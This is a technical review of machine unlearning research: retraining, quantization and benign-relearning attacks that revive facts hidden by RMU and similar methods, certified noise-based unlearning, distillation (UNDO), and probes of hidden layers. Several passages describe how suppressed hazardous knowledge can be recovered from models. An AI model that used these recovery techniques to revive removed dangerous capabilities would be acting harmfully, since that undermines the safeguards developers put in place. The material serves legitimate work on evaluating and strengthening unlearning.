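| Method | Recovery rate, facts from pretraining | Recovery rate, birthdays from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | At least 88% | Below 35% |
| RMU | At least 88% | High |
| Random incorrect answers | At least 88% | Below 35% |

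All three methods had therefore mostly hidden the facts learned in pretraining rather than removed them. Training on random incorrect answers had also initially lowered accuracy less than the other two methods. The recovery rate is not adjusted for guessing, but adjusting it would make little difference. If the original model scores 68%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of 60%, which is still about four fifths of the original model's advantage over guessing.

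Increasing the strength of RMU damaged other knowledge before it removed the target knowledge. When Deeb and Roger increased it on the Years dataset until accuracy on the retain set had dropped to 25%, retraining still brought back most of the forgotten dates.

### Why the birthdays gave a different result

For the birthdays, Deeb and Roger could estimate how a model without the facts would score. They took a model that had never learned the birthdays, trained it on T and tested it on V. Its best score was 31.2%, not far above guessing. A recovery rate below 35% means a score below 35%, so gradient difference and random incorrect answers may have removed nearly all the birthdays.

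This result reverses an earlier one. According to a companion post, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, the original dataset contained duplicate names with different birthdays. A reviewer's question exposed the mistake. With the flawed data, retraining had recovered the birthdays, but with the corrected data it mostly didn't. The results for facts from pretraining did not change.

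Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. If so, tests that fine-tune a model on invented facts may make forgetting methods look more reliable than they are. But they had only one such dataset, and RMU failed even on that.

They also checked whether the test would detect facts known to be hidden. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly. They then used gradient difference on the second half, with other birthdays as the retain set, so the model had to withhold some people's birthdays but still give others'. Accuracy on the forget set dropped to 35%, although the layers that had learned the birthdays were unchanged. Retraining quickly raised accuracy to 83%.

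Deeb and Roger warn that the test can miss hidden facts if a method hides each one in a separate part of the network, because retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. A high recovery rate is therefore strong evidence that the facts were hidden, but a low rate is weaker evidence that they were removed.

### Repeating the test in 2025 and 2026

RMU does no better in a more recent version of the test. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies this version to Llama 3.1 8B and compares RMU with several modifications. These are the results on Years.

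| Method | Accuracy on dates before retraining (%) | Accuracy on dates after retraining (%) | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.4 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 33.0 | 64.3 | 56.8 |
| RMU + CIR | 30.7 | 37.4 | 57.1 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 | 33.7 | 57.2 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.0 | 51.5 | 60.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 30.9 | 63.8 |

MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original directions instead of toward a random vector. CIR and MCU both try to make forgetting harder to reverse. Both start from the observation that activations for the text to be forgotten vary mostly along a few directions, called the dominant components, which many examples share. Ordinary forgetting changes the activations mainly along these directions, and retraining easily changes them back.

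Xiao and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the share of the change along component k that T steps of retraining will reverse:

1 − exp(−a·σₖ²·T),

where σₖ² is the variance of the activations along that component and a is a constant. By the time retraining has reversed 90% of the change along one component, it has reversed only about 2% along another with a hundredth of the variance. MCU therefore subtracts the average activation direction and the dominant components from h(t) before computing the forgetting loss. CIR removes dominant components from the gradient.

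The combination almost eliminated recovery on Years, but with RMU the model also lost 8 points on MMLU. MLP Breaking did much less damage. A more important reason for caution is that MCU moves the changes toward directions that Xiao and colleagues associate with individual examples. This resembles the case Deeb and Roger warned about, in which each fact is hidden separately and retraining on other facts can't reveal it. The formula also describes slow recovery, which doesn't mean the knowledge is gone, though Xiao and colleagues argue that even unlimited retraining would not reliably reconstruct the changes along minor components.

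*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) shows how a single retraining run can mislead. Its method divides the facts into three groups, A, B and C, and forgets A first, then A and B, then all three. At each stage, training protects the groups not yet targeted. The table gives recovery rates on Years for the RMU-based version after retraining in multiple-choice format.

| Group used for retraining | Recovery of A | Recovery of B | Recovery of C |
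|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.42 | – | 0.81 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.46 | – |

Retraining on B brought back a substantial part of group A, but a tester who retrained only on C would conclude that the model had lost group A completely. Retraining on C probably undoes only the last stage of forgetting.

Some forgotten answers return without retraining. *Reversing unlearning with compression techniques* rounded a model's weights to fewer digits, a common way to save memory. The correct answers to the forgotten questions had a probability of 0.992 in the original model and 0.104 in the retrained reference. RMU reduced the probability to 0.067. Rounding the weights to 8 bits raised it only to 0.083, but rounding to 4 bits raised it to 0.649. With 4-bit rounding, the probability also rose from 0.028 to 0.672 for gradient difference, but only to 0.210 for another method, SimNPO.

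Rounding can have this effect because training a model to forget often changes each weight only slightly. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart, an original weight of 0.32 and a changed weight of 0.34 both round to 0.3, which erases the change. Rounding adds no information about the forgotten answers, so they must have remained in the weights. The comparison with a retrained reference makes this unusually direct evidence that RMU had hidden the answers.

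Further training can restore much of the hazardous knowledge that RMU suppresses. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) confirms it.

Newer methods have improved on these results but haven't matched a retrained model. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models trained with the proposed method relearned invented facts more slowly than models trained with gradient ascent or taught to answer "I don't know", but faster than the retrained model. *BLADE* (2026) reports that its method is also less effective when the model trains on the forget set for one epoch. Most of these tests used open models with 1 to 9 billion weights, so they don't show how well such methods would work on the strongest current models, which are much larger.

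### Harmless text that brings forgotten answers back

A model can relearn forgotten text from training data that contains none of it, which researchers call benign relearning. In a 2025 experiment by Hu and colleagues, a model that had forgotten a passage from a Harry Potter novel reproduced it after training on general descriptions of the characters. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that similar sentence structure between the new and forgotten text matters more than a shared topic, which had been the usual explanation.

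Yoon and colleagues first re-examined a benchmark called BLUR, which had ranked training texts by how closely their topics matched the forgotten material. Training on closer texts had seemed to revive more of that material, but the sets of text differed in size, so the models trained for different numbers of steps. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and recorded the best recovery during training, most of the advantage disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text revived about as much as descriptions of Harry Potter.

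Yoon and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment with TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A Llama 2 model that had learned all of them had to forget ten authors. The researchers then tried to recover those authors' names with two kinds of training data. One set contained questions about other facts on the same authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions about the names of different authors, in the same form as the forgotten questions: "What is the full name of the author born in…?"

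Training on questions about different authors revived far more names than training on other details about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the other details revived no names, while a few steps on questions of the same form about different authors brought some back. An answer counted only if it contained the author's exact full name. Training on questions about other authors can't teach the model a name such as Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, so the names must have come from the old weights.

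To explain this, Yoon and colleagues divided each answer into a template, such as "The full name of the author is", and a keyword, the name itself. They measured

loss ratio = average loss on template tokens ÷ average loss on keyword tokens.

Every forgotten answer used nearly the same template. The ratio rose steadily during forgetting, so the model was mostly learning to avoid that template. Training on similar questions restored the template, and the model could then complete the sentence with the name it still stored.

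Rewording the forgotten questions in many ways before training the model to forget them weakened this effect. After 50 steps of forgetting with the reworded questions, further training did not bring back any names. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, because it needed fewer steps to forget. Its answers about the other authors scored 0.41 on a standard measure of how closely they matched the correct text, compared with 0.10 without rewording.

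Yoon and colleagues tested gradient ascent and two related methods, none of which uses random targets. RMU could have a similar weakness, because its loss weights every token of the forget text equally and most tokens are part of the sentence structure. Training on random incorrect answers is different, because the false sentences keep the template and change only the keyword. Deeb and Roger still recovered most of the facts learned in pretraining after using that method, so suppressing the template can't be the only way facts stay hidden.

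*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a theory of benign relearning. Forgetting can make a model less likely to express knowledge while leaving the knowledge intact. Training on new text can then revive the knowledge, even if the text never states it, provided the training also raises the probability of answers that contain it. The theory covers knowledge from fine-tuning but not from pretraining, where Deeb and Roger found the highest recovery.

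None of these experiments applied the same harmless training to a retrained reference model. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) makes this comparison for knowledge graph embeddings, which represent facts as relations between vectors and are small enough to retrain. Most tests of large language models use independent or invented facts instead.

### Documents full of false facts

A few false sentences may not displace a fact that the model has read many times in different contexts. The companion post to Deeb and Roger's paper suggests a more thorough approach, which is to train the model on whole documents containing false information about the subject. If the model can't separate true information from false, its knowledge is almost as useless as no knowledge. The post describes training on random incorrect answers as the simplest form of this idea and reports that it did not work.

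In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on false documents could suppress models' knowledge of a hazardous subject. They used a language model to rewrite documents in two ways, one with errors that a non-expert would not notice and one with radical changes, and mixed the results into the data for the final phase of pretraining. The false documents did not substantially suppress the knowledge and often increased the models' scores on tests of it.

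O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the documents may have made the models familiar enough with the subject's vocabulary to guess better on multiple-choice questions. They also suggest that the errors probably did not form a coherent set of false beliefs, because the language model had rewritten each document separately. Filtering the true documents out of the training data worked better, and models trained on the filtered data resisted later retraining far longer than models treated after training. The experiment mainly used the false documents alongside this filtering, so it is a weaker test of whether they can overwrite what a model already knows.

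*RESTOR Knowledge Recovery in Machine Unlearning* (2025), which used harmless facts, suggests that training on wrong answers can at least damage a model's knowledge. The study trained models on incorrect facts about 50 entities, such as people and places, which degraded their true knowledge of them. It then tested forgetting methods, including gradient ascent, which removed the false facts well but was poor at restoring the true ones. This doesn't prove that the true facts were gone, because gradient ascent may have suppressed them along with the false ones.

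Even a successful version would have drawbacks. The companion post points out that users could believe the fabricated information. People could also compile lists of the planted errors, or ask the same question many times and check the different answers against an outside source.

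## Adding noise to the weights and training again

Adding noise to the weights damages both wanted and unwanted associations, and Hinton and Plaut calculated that retraining on some of them also revives others. Three groups have tried to make the damage more selective or more permanent. Golatkar and colleagues direct the noise at weights that matter little for the retained data. Koloskova and colleagues add enough noise to mathematically guarantee forgetting. Lee and colleagues damage the whole network and then control what it learns as it recovers.

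### Noise that the retained data can tolerate

Enough noise in every weight will make any network forget, but it will also make the network useless. Golatkar and colleagues therefore minimise a sum that they call the Forgetting Lagrangian:

average loss on the retain set after adding noise + λ KL(P ‖ P₀).

P and P₀ are the distributions of the noisy weights for networks trained with and without the forget set, respectively. The divergence between them limits how much anyone could learn about the forget set from the weights. The number λ sets the importance of forgetting relative to accuracy.

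The best amount of noise is easiest to derive for a single weight. Suppose that leaving out the forget set would typically have changed the weight by s, and that the retained loss has curvature F in that weight. Noise with variance v raises the retained loss by about Fv/2 and leaves about s²/(2v) of information, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The sum Fv/2 + λs²/(2v) is smallest when v = s√(λ/F). For the whole network, this gives

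new weights = w + (λs²)^¼ F^(−¼) n,

where n is standard Gaussian noise. In practice, F is the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, as in elastic weight consolidation, calculated on the retain set.

For example, let s = 0.1 and λ = 0.01. A weight with F = 1 receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which leaves 0.5 nats of information and raises the retained loss by 0.005. A weight with F = 0.0001 receives noise with a standard deviation of 1, which leaves 0.005 nats and raises the loss by 0.00005. For either weight, the remaining information multiplied by the rise in loss is Fs²/4, regardless of λ, so halving the information doubles the rise in loss.

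The method works best if some weights matter only for the forget set. Golatkar and colleagues illustrate this with two digit classifiers that start from the same random weights, one trained with 5s and one without. Some filters specialise in 5s and differ between the two networks, while others are the same in both. Noise can destroy the specialised filters without much effect on how the network classifies other digits.

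In the full method, the owner first moves the weights toward the point where retraining would have ended, then adds noise to cover the remaining error. The diagonal matrix was too inaccurate for that move in deep networks, so Golatkar and colleagues only added the noise. Skipping the move relies on the original and retrained weights already being close. They made this more likely by pretraining the networks on separate images and then training them only briefly on the data that included the forget set.

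### Results with Fisher noise

Golatkar and colleagues tested the noise on a small image classifier. The table compares it with training on random labels. The last column is their upper bound on the information that Fisher noise leaves in the weights.

| Forget set | Error on it, reference / random labels / Fisher noise (%) | Error on retain set with Fisher noise (%) | Information bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
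| 100 photographs of one celebrity | 15.3 / 6.0 / 8.0 | 4.8 | 3,300 |
| All photographs of one celebrity | 100 / 90.2 / 100 | 3.3 | 13,200 |
| 100 CIFAR-10 images | 19.3 / 0.0 / 23.3 | 8.0 | 33,400 |
| One CIFAR-10 class | 100 / 88.1 / 100 | 2.6 | 458,100 |

Fisher noise came closer to the reference than random labels did in all four tasks, but it also damaged the retained knowledge. The reference made no errors on the retain set.

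The information bounds are too loose to guarantee much. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, so a bound of 458,100 nats is about 92 nats per image, while a label with ten possible values carries at most 2.3 nats. The method did far better on a small logistic regression problem, where the divergence fell from 103 nats to 0.72.

In relearning tests, networks treated with random labels or gradient ascent recovered the forgotten class quickly, as did a network that had lost only the class's output unit. Networks treated with Fisher noise took longer, closer to the time a retrained network needed. This suggests that the noise removed more, although general damage can also slow relearning, as with UNSIR. The method may transfer poorly to other networks, since noise in the weights ruined the ResNet-18 in Tarun and colleagues' comparison.

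### A guarantee of similarity to retraining

In certified unlearning, the owner chooses a guarantee first and then calculates how much noise it requires. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, adapt their definition from differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting what a result can reveal about the data behind it. Let U be the network after forgetting and R the output of a procedure that never had access to the forget set. The guarantee holds if, for every set O of possible networks,

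Pr[U ∈ O] ≤ e^ε Pr[R ∈ O] + δ,

and the same is true with U and R exchanged. Smaller values of ε and δ mean that the two distributions are closer.

Koloskova and colleagues use ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Suppose someone receives the weights and at first thinks they are equally likely to have come from U or R. Apart from the tiny allowance δ, no test of the weights can make that person more than 73% sure of either answer. This limit applies to probes, relearning tests and tests of the outputs.

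R is a network retrained without the forget set and then given the same clipping and noise as the original, so it differs slightly from the retrained reference used elsewhere. Because R and the original both go through these steps, both can be inaccurate and still satisfy the guarantee.

### Why clipping and noise are enough

The simplest way to meet the guarantee is output perturbation, which adds all the noise at once. The original and retrained networks could be any distance apart, but a fixed amount of noise can only mask a limited distance, so the owner clips the weights first. If the vector of all weights is longer than C₀, the owner shrinks it to that length, so any two clipped networks are at most 2C₀ apart.

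Adding Gaussian noise then turns each network into a distribution over possible networks, and more noise makes the distributions overlap more. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the standard formula requires noise with a standard deviation of 9.7C₀ in every weight. In a network with 20,000 weights, the noise vector is about 1,370 times as long as the longest permitted weight vector.

Koloskova and colleagues instead spread the noise over many steps of fine-tuning on the retain set. After the initial clipping, each step replaces the weights x with

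x − γ(clip(g, C₁) + λx) + noise,

where g is the gradient on retained data, clip(g, C₁) limits its length to C₁, γ is the learning rate and λ now sets the strength of weight decay, which pulls every weight toward zero.

We can see why this works by comparing two runs of the procedure, one starting from the original network and one from the retrained network. Clipping the gradients ensures that a step can push the two runs apart by at most 2γC₁. Weight decay brings them closer, and the noise masks part of the remaining distance. Masking a distance weakens the guarantee in proportion to the square of that distance, so masking a distance of 10 in one step weakens it by 100 units, while masking it in ten pieces of length 1 weakens it by only 10 in total.

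Without weight decay, T steps have to mask a total distance of up to 2C₀ + 2γC₁T. The proof shows that this noise variance per step is enough:

σ² = 9 log(1/δ) (C₀ + γC₁T)² / (ε²T).

The noise variance per step is smallest when T = C₀/(γC₁), because further steps add more distance than they help to mask. The total variance over all steps is no smaller than with output perturbation, but the network can repair some of the damage between additions of noise.

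The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the loss. Earlier guarantees required the loss to be convex (with no separate valleys) or at least smooth. After the noisy phase, the owner can train normally on the retain set without weakening the guarantee, because that training doesn't use the forget set.

A second version clips the whole weight vector instead of the gradient at every step. Each step then multiplies δ by a fixed factor below 1, and the owner repeats the steps until δ is small enough.

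*Langevin Unlearning* (2024) describes a related method that uses noisy gradient descent for both the original training and forgetting. A stronger privacy guarantee in the original training reduces the number of steps needed to forget. Koloskova and colleagues point out that the loss must be smooth and the owner must be able to calculate how smooth it is, which rules out most modern networks.

### What the guarantee costs

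Koloskova and colleagues tested their method on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 20,000 weights, which had to forget a random 10% of its training images. The noisy phase took fewer than 100 steps. In the run they plot, it reduced accuracy almost to zero, and normal training then restored it. The table lists the number of epochs needed to reach each level of accuracy.

| Accuracy | Retraining | Output perturbation | Gradient clipping | Weight clipping |
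|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 | 24 |

The saving falls to about a fifth at 50% accuracy, which is still low for this dataset. In another experiment, Koloskova and colleagues froze a ResNet-18 pretrained on public images and trained only a small network on top of it. Gradient clipping reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 9 epochs, about 10% faster than retraining. On CIFAR-100 it reached 60% in 32 epochs, compared with 34 for retraining.

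The method works less well in larger networks. In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) applied it to ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% and did not recover in 300 further training steps. With d weights, the noise vector has a typical length of σ√d, while the length of the clipped gradient never exceeds C₁, so the noise overwhelms the training signal in a network with millions of weights.

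Dolgova and Stich also explain why such a guarantee makes it hard to save time. With clipping, the guarantee holds for every possible pair of starting networks, including the trained network and an untrained one. Suppose the procedure misses a target accuracy 1% of the time when it starts from the trained network. With ε = 1, it then misses at most about 2.7% of the time when it starts from random weights. So if the procedure were much faster than retraining, it would also be a faster way to train a network from scratch.

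This casts doubt on Koloskova and colleagues' explanation for their savings, that the network keeps useful information from its original training. In the run they plot, γ is 0.01 and λ is 50, so each step halves the old weights. After 30 steps, the old weights have shrunk by a factor of about a billion, and noise has taken their place. The network still overtook the retrained one after about an epoch of normal training. The noisy phase may instead have produced a better starting point than the usual random weights. Running the same procedure from an untrained network would test this, but Koloskova and colleagues compared their procedure only with other methods.

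Dolgova and Stich propose two changes. They add noise to one block of weights at a time while the others stay fixed, and they calculate the amount of noise from an estimate of the distance between the original and retrained networks instead of the worst-case distance, 2C₀. They report that these changes greatly reduced the loss of accuracy on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. However, the guarantee now holds only if the two networks are as close as estimated.

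*Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) adapts the noise to the example being deleted. For noisy training, its full guarantee covers only ridge regression, a simple linear method. Extending it to deep networks remains an open problem.

### Testing the guarantee

Two of the researchers behind noisy fine-tuning helped develop a test for such guarantees, described in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026). In each run, half the candidate examples are selected at random. A network is trained on these and the retain set, and is then made to forget the selected examples. An auditor who knows the algorithms but not which examples were selected tries to guess them from the network's outputs. If the guesses are right much more often than chance, they give a lower bound on ε.

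One method in the test takes a step similar to the one in Golatkar and colleagues' full formula and then adds Gaussian noise to every weight. Its guarantee holds only for convex losses. On a CIFAR-100 network, whose loss is not convex, the audit found an ε of at least 142.5 for a random forget set. An ε of 10 already allows probabilities to differ by a factor of 22,000, so 142.5 means practically no protection. Further training on the retain set alone, without noise, also did badly, with an ε of at least 81.5.

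The weight-clipping version of noisy fine-tuning passed the audit, with a lower limit on ε of about zero. This is weak support because the limit stayed near zero even at settings that guaranteed only ε = 100,000. The auditor also tried to identify 4,500 individual images for the methods without valid guarantees, but only six batches of 750 images for noisy fine-tuning. Sarmasarkar and colleagues note that fewer candidates lower the highest value the test can detect. For noisy fine-tuning, the proof is therefore much stronger evidence than the audit.

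### What the guarantee does not cover

The guarantee covers the examples in the forget set, not everything they show. The network may still recognise a person in those examples if other photographs of that person remain in the retain set. Triantafillou and colleagues call this kind of forgetting "untraining".

The guarantee also covers frozen parts of the network only if they never learned from the forget set. In the ResNet-18 experiment, the frozen layers had trained only on separate public images. The proof allows for several deletion requests in a row, but not if someone chooses later requests after seeing the results of earlier ones. Because the guarantee is about the procedure, nobody can confirm it by inspecting a single finished network.

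### Copying a model that never learned the skill

Nobody can easily list every text that a language model learned a skill from. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues therefore tried to remove skills through a model's outputs. Distillation means training a student network to copy a teacher's outputs.

They first tested whether a student whose outputs matched those of a model that never learned the material would really have forgotten it. They trained a language model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and trained a second model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until the two agreed almost perfectly.

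In effect, the bilingual model trained on the outputs of a retrained reference model, which Chundawat and colleagues could only approximate. This still only hid its knowledge of Korean. When the bilingual and English-only models trained on Korean for up to 500 steps, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A student that started from random weights and copied the same outputs learned Korean at about the same rate as the English-only model. This student and the bilingual model had the same teacher, so the bilingual model's advantage must have come from its old weights.

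In practice, the owner has no English-only model to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore used ordinary forgetting methods to suppress Korean in the bilingual model, then trained a student with random weights to copy the suppressed model. They did the same with models that had learned arithmetic, suppressing multiplication and division but keeping addition and subtraction. The students resisted relearning far better than the suppressed models, and some resisted it almost as well as a model trained from scratch on filtered data.

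### Why the student need not inherit hidden knowledge

A student with random weights can learn about a suppressed skill only from the training text and the teacher's outputs. MaxEnt, one of the methods Lee and colleagues used, trains the teacher to give every possible next token equal probability after Korean text. The student has to recognise Korean to copy this, but the targets don't show which word should come next. Knowledge in the teacher's hidden layers that doesn't affect its outputs can't affect the student.

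This depends on the teacher's outputs containing no trace of the forgotten knowledge. A teacher trained on random incorrect answers may rank the right answer last, and a student could copy that ranking. The risk is also greater when forgetting a class of images, because if a teacher gives equal probabilities for cats but confident answers for dogs and trucks, the student has to learn to tell cats apart from the other two.

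The student's resistance to relearning also depends on the quality of the teacher. In the arithmetic test, MaxEnt left the teacher with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. RMU left it with 62% and 6.8%, and the student that copied the RMU teacher resisted relearning less well.

### UNDO and the price of permanence

Training a student from random weights costs about as much as training the original model. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), in which the student starts as a damaged copy of the suppressed model:

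starting weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβN.

N contains random values like those normally used to initialize a new network. α sets how much of the suppressed model to replace, and β scales the noise. With α = 0, the student starts as an exact copy of the suppressed model, and with α = β = 1 it starts from scratch. The student then trains to match the suppressed model's outputs until it reaches 95% of that model's performance on the retained skill or has trained on the whole pretraining dataset once.

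The training text includes the forgotten subject, with the suppressed outputs as targets, so the repair also works against the revival that Hinton and Plaut observed.

Lee and colleagues measured resistance to relearning on a scale from 0 for suppression alone to 1 for a model trained from scratch on filtered data. More damage gave more resistance but required more repair. For Korean, resistance and repair rose together roughly in a straight line, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. For arithmetic, α had to be at least 0.55 to help meaningfully. At the strongest settings, UNDO matched the model trained on filtered data while using 60–80% of the computation. The owner also had to label only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

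The formula treats all weights alike, so whatever remains of the old network could speed up relearning of the forgotten knowledge as well as repair of the abilities meant to be kept. This explains why UNDO can't both save a lot of compute and strongly resist relearning. Fisher noise is meant to avoid this conflict by damaging only selected weights, but it depends on the forgotten knowledge being stored largely in weights that other knowledge doesn't use.

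The noise itself contributes little. In the main comparison, α was 0.6 and β was 0.1, so the old weights shrank to 40% of their size and the added noise was only 6% as large as the random weights in a new network. Across a range of settings, α had a much larger effect than β, and shrinking the weights without any noise could also work. Shrinking alone can be undone by multiplying the weights by 2.5, so when β is zero, any lasting removal must happen during the repair.

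At these settings, UNDO resisted 500 steps of relearning better than the other methods in the comparison. These included RepNoise, which pushes the model's hidden representations of the forgotten subject toward noise.

The results were weaker for Gemma 2 2B, an open language model with about two billion weights. Lee and colleagues tried to remove its hazardous knowledge with α = 0.25 and no noise. UNDO made relearning harder, but the models scored 4.88% lower on MMLU on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability. Stronger damage was not practical with the available training:

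| α | MMLU accuracy after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

The last figure is no better than chance. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, since it used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the 2 trillion in Gemma's original training. With α = 0.6, the small models had needed about 35% of their pretraining data for the language task and 20% for arithmetic. The same percentages of Gemma's training data would be 400 to 700 billion tokens.

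## Testing whether a forgotten class is still inside the network

Certified unlearning comes with a proof, but most noise-based methods do not, so someone has to test the finished network. The usual tests look at outputs, such as accuracy on the forget set or the success of a membership attack. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that no output-based test can show that information is gone. They also looked inside networks that had forgotten a digit by 14 methods and compared them with retrained networks.

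### Why outputs cannot settle the question

The simplest example of the problem is deleting an output unit, which leaves every hidden layer unchanged. The owner of a digit classifier can delete the unit for 3 by setting its weights to zero and its bias to a large negative number, such as −10⁹. (With a bias of zero, 3 would still have the highest score whenever all the other scores were negative.) The network then never outputs "3", so its accuracy on 3s is zero. Its accuracy on the other digits cannot fall and may rise, because an 8 previously misclassified as a 3 may now be classified correctly.

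A careful tester might notice that this network's outputs differ from those of a retrained one, but the general proof covers that case too. Let g be any network, such as a retrained reference, and let f be the original network. Their last hidden layers turn an input x into the activations h_g(x) and h_f(x). Now build a third network whose last hidden layer contains both sets of activations, and give those from f a weight of zero:

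output = V h_g(x) + 0 h_f(x) + b,

where V and b are the weights and biases of g's last layer. The output equals that of g for every possible input, so every score calculated from outputs is the same for both networks. But a probe of the combined layer can find anything it could have found in the original network. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built such a network from a classifier retrained without 3s. Its outputs matched the retrained classifier's exactly, while its hidden layer revealed which images were 3s slightly better than the original's did.

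The proof shows that outputs are insufficient evidence, not that any particular method hides information. It assumes that the tester doesn't know what the hidden layer computes. If the hidden layer is fixed and known and has d activations, the tester can work out the last layer's weights from the outputs for d suitable inputs.

Networks with fixed hidden layers also allow a different kind of proof, based on how the weights were calculated. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built classifiers with features designed in advance and a last layer fitted by ridge regression. The fit depends only on two sums over the training data, so the owner can subtract the deleted examples' contributions and solve again, much as a user can subtract an outer product from a Hebbian network. The result matched full retraining, up to rounding error, in all 2,400 deletion requests. But accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 49%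 with the hand-designed features. Features from a large pretrained network raised it to 98%, but the guarantee didn't cover the data used to train that network.

### Three probes and a reference

For ordinary trained networks, Bhattacharjee and colleagues used three linear probes of the last hidden layer:

- The first fits a new last layer on correctly labelled images of every class, while the hidden layers stay fixed. It measures how many images of the forgotten class the new layer recognises.
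- The second fits a linear map from the network's activations to those of the original network. The original last layer then classifies the result. This requires a copy of the original network.
- The third tries to predict from the activations whether an image belongs to the forgotten class. Its score, R², is the share of the variation in class membership that a linear formula explains.

Even retrained networks score above zero, because the features that detect the curves in 5s and 8s also help to separate 3s from other digits. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore define

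ProbeGap = |score of the tested network − average score of retrained networks|

and report it alongside the range of the retrained scores. A score within that range is reassuring only for the layer and the type of probe used, so they recommend testing every layer.

### Fourteen attempts to forget the digit 3

The main experiment used a small image classifier with two convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 64 units. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained three original networks and five retrained networks as references, and tuned most of the forgetting methods to match the references' outputs. The table shows averages for some of the methods on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with the retrained networks' range in brackets.

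| Network | Accuracy on 3s (%) | With a new last layer (%) | Mapped back to original features (%) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.8 | 97.5 | 97.1 | 0.84 |
| Retrained reference | 0 | 95.3 (94–96) | 58.6 (47–71) | 0.73 (0.66–0.75) |
| Output unit deleted | 0 | 97.5 | 97.1 | 0.84 |
| Random labels | 0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 0.82 |
| SalUn, simplified | 0 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 0.80 |
| Further training on other digits | 0 | 97.7 | 84.1 | 0.79 |
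| Projection edit | 0 | 78.6 | 18.9 | 0.38 |

Twelve of the 14 methods reduced accuracy on 3s to zero, so output accuracy did not distinguish them, but the map back to the original features clearly did. After a network was trained on random labels, the map recovered 96.5% of the 3s, almost as many as in the original network and far more than in retrained ones. By this measure, training on random labels had little more effect than deleting the output unit. The result was similar on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, where the map recovered 86.3% of the forgotten class after training on random labels, compared with 42.6% in retrained networks and 87.7% in the original.

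Fitting a new last layer was a less sensitive test, because the new layer recognised 95.3% of the 3s even in networks retrained without any 3s. The figure for random labels was 98.5%, only 3.2 percentage points higher. Without the retrained networks for comparison, a tester might wrongly attribute almost all of that 98.5% to knowledge that survived from the original training.

On MNIST, nine of the 14 methods fell above the retrained range on the map, and the other five fell below it. The networks were small and the competing methods had only one round of tuning, so the exact ranking may not carry over to larger networks.

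### The same test on photographs

Gao and colleagues ran the new-last-layer test on ResNet-18 after it had forgotten one class of CIFAR-10. During random-label training, the network's accuracy on the forgotten class dropped almost to zero within the first few steps, while its accuracy with a new last layer stayed nearly constant to the end. Training longer on the wrong labels therefore did not remove the class from the hidden layer.

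An attacker needs very little data to exploit this. Ha, Park and Yoon (2025), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, took five images of the forgotten class, averaged their activations and scaled the average to length 1. They then replaced the class's row of weights in the last layer with

α × scaled average + (1 − α) × old row,

choosing α so that accuracy on the retained classes fell by no more than one percentage point. This requires no training. It worked where brief fine-tuning on a few images had mostly failed, so a failed relearning attempt is weak evidence that a class is gone.

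The table gives both sets of results for one forgotten CIFAR-10 class. The first column shows accuracy on test images, and the second shows accuracy on the forgotten training images.

| Network | With a new last layer (%) | With five averaged images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 100.0 |
| Retrained reference | 77.4 | 58.7 |
| Random labels | 92.5 | 64.1 |
| SalUn | 92.6 | 95.3 |
| UNSIR | 85.3 | not tested |

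SalUn is well above the reference in both tests. Random labels are well above it in the first but only slightly above it in the second, perhaps because the two teams trained their networks differently. UNSIR comes closer to the reference than random labels do. When the network had to forget three classes, the new last layer recognised 67.3% of their images after retraining, 70.6% after UNSIR and 90.3% after random labels. This fits the earlier argument that UNSIR can't succeed by changing the last layer alone.

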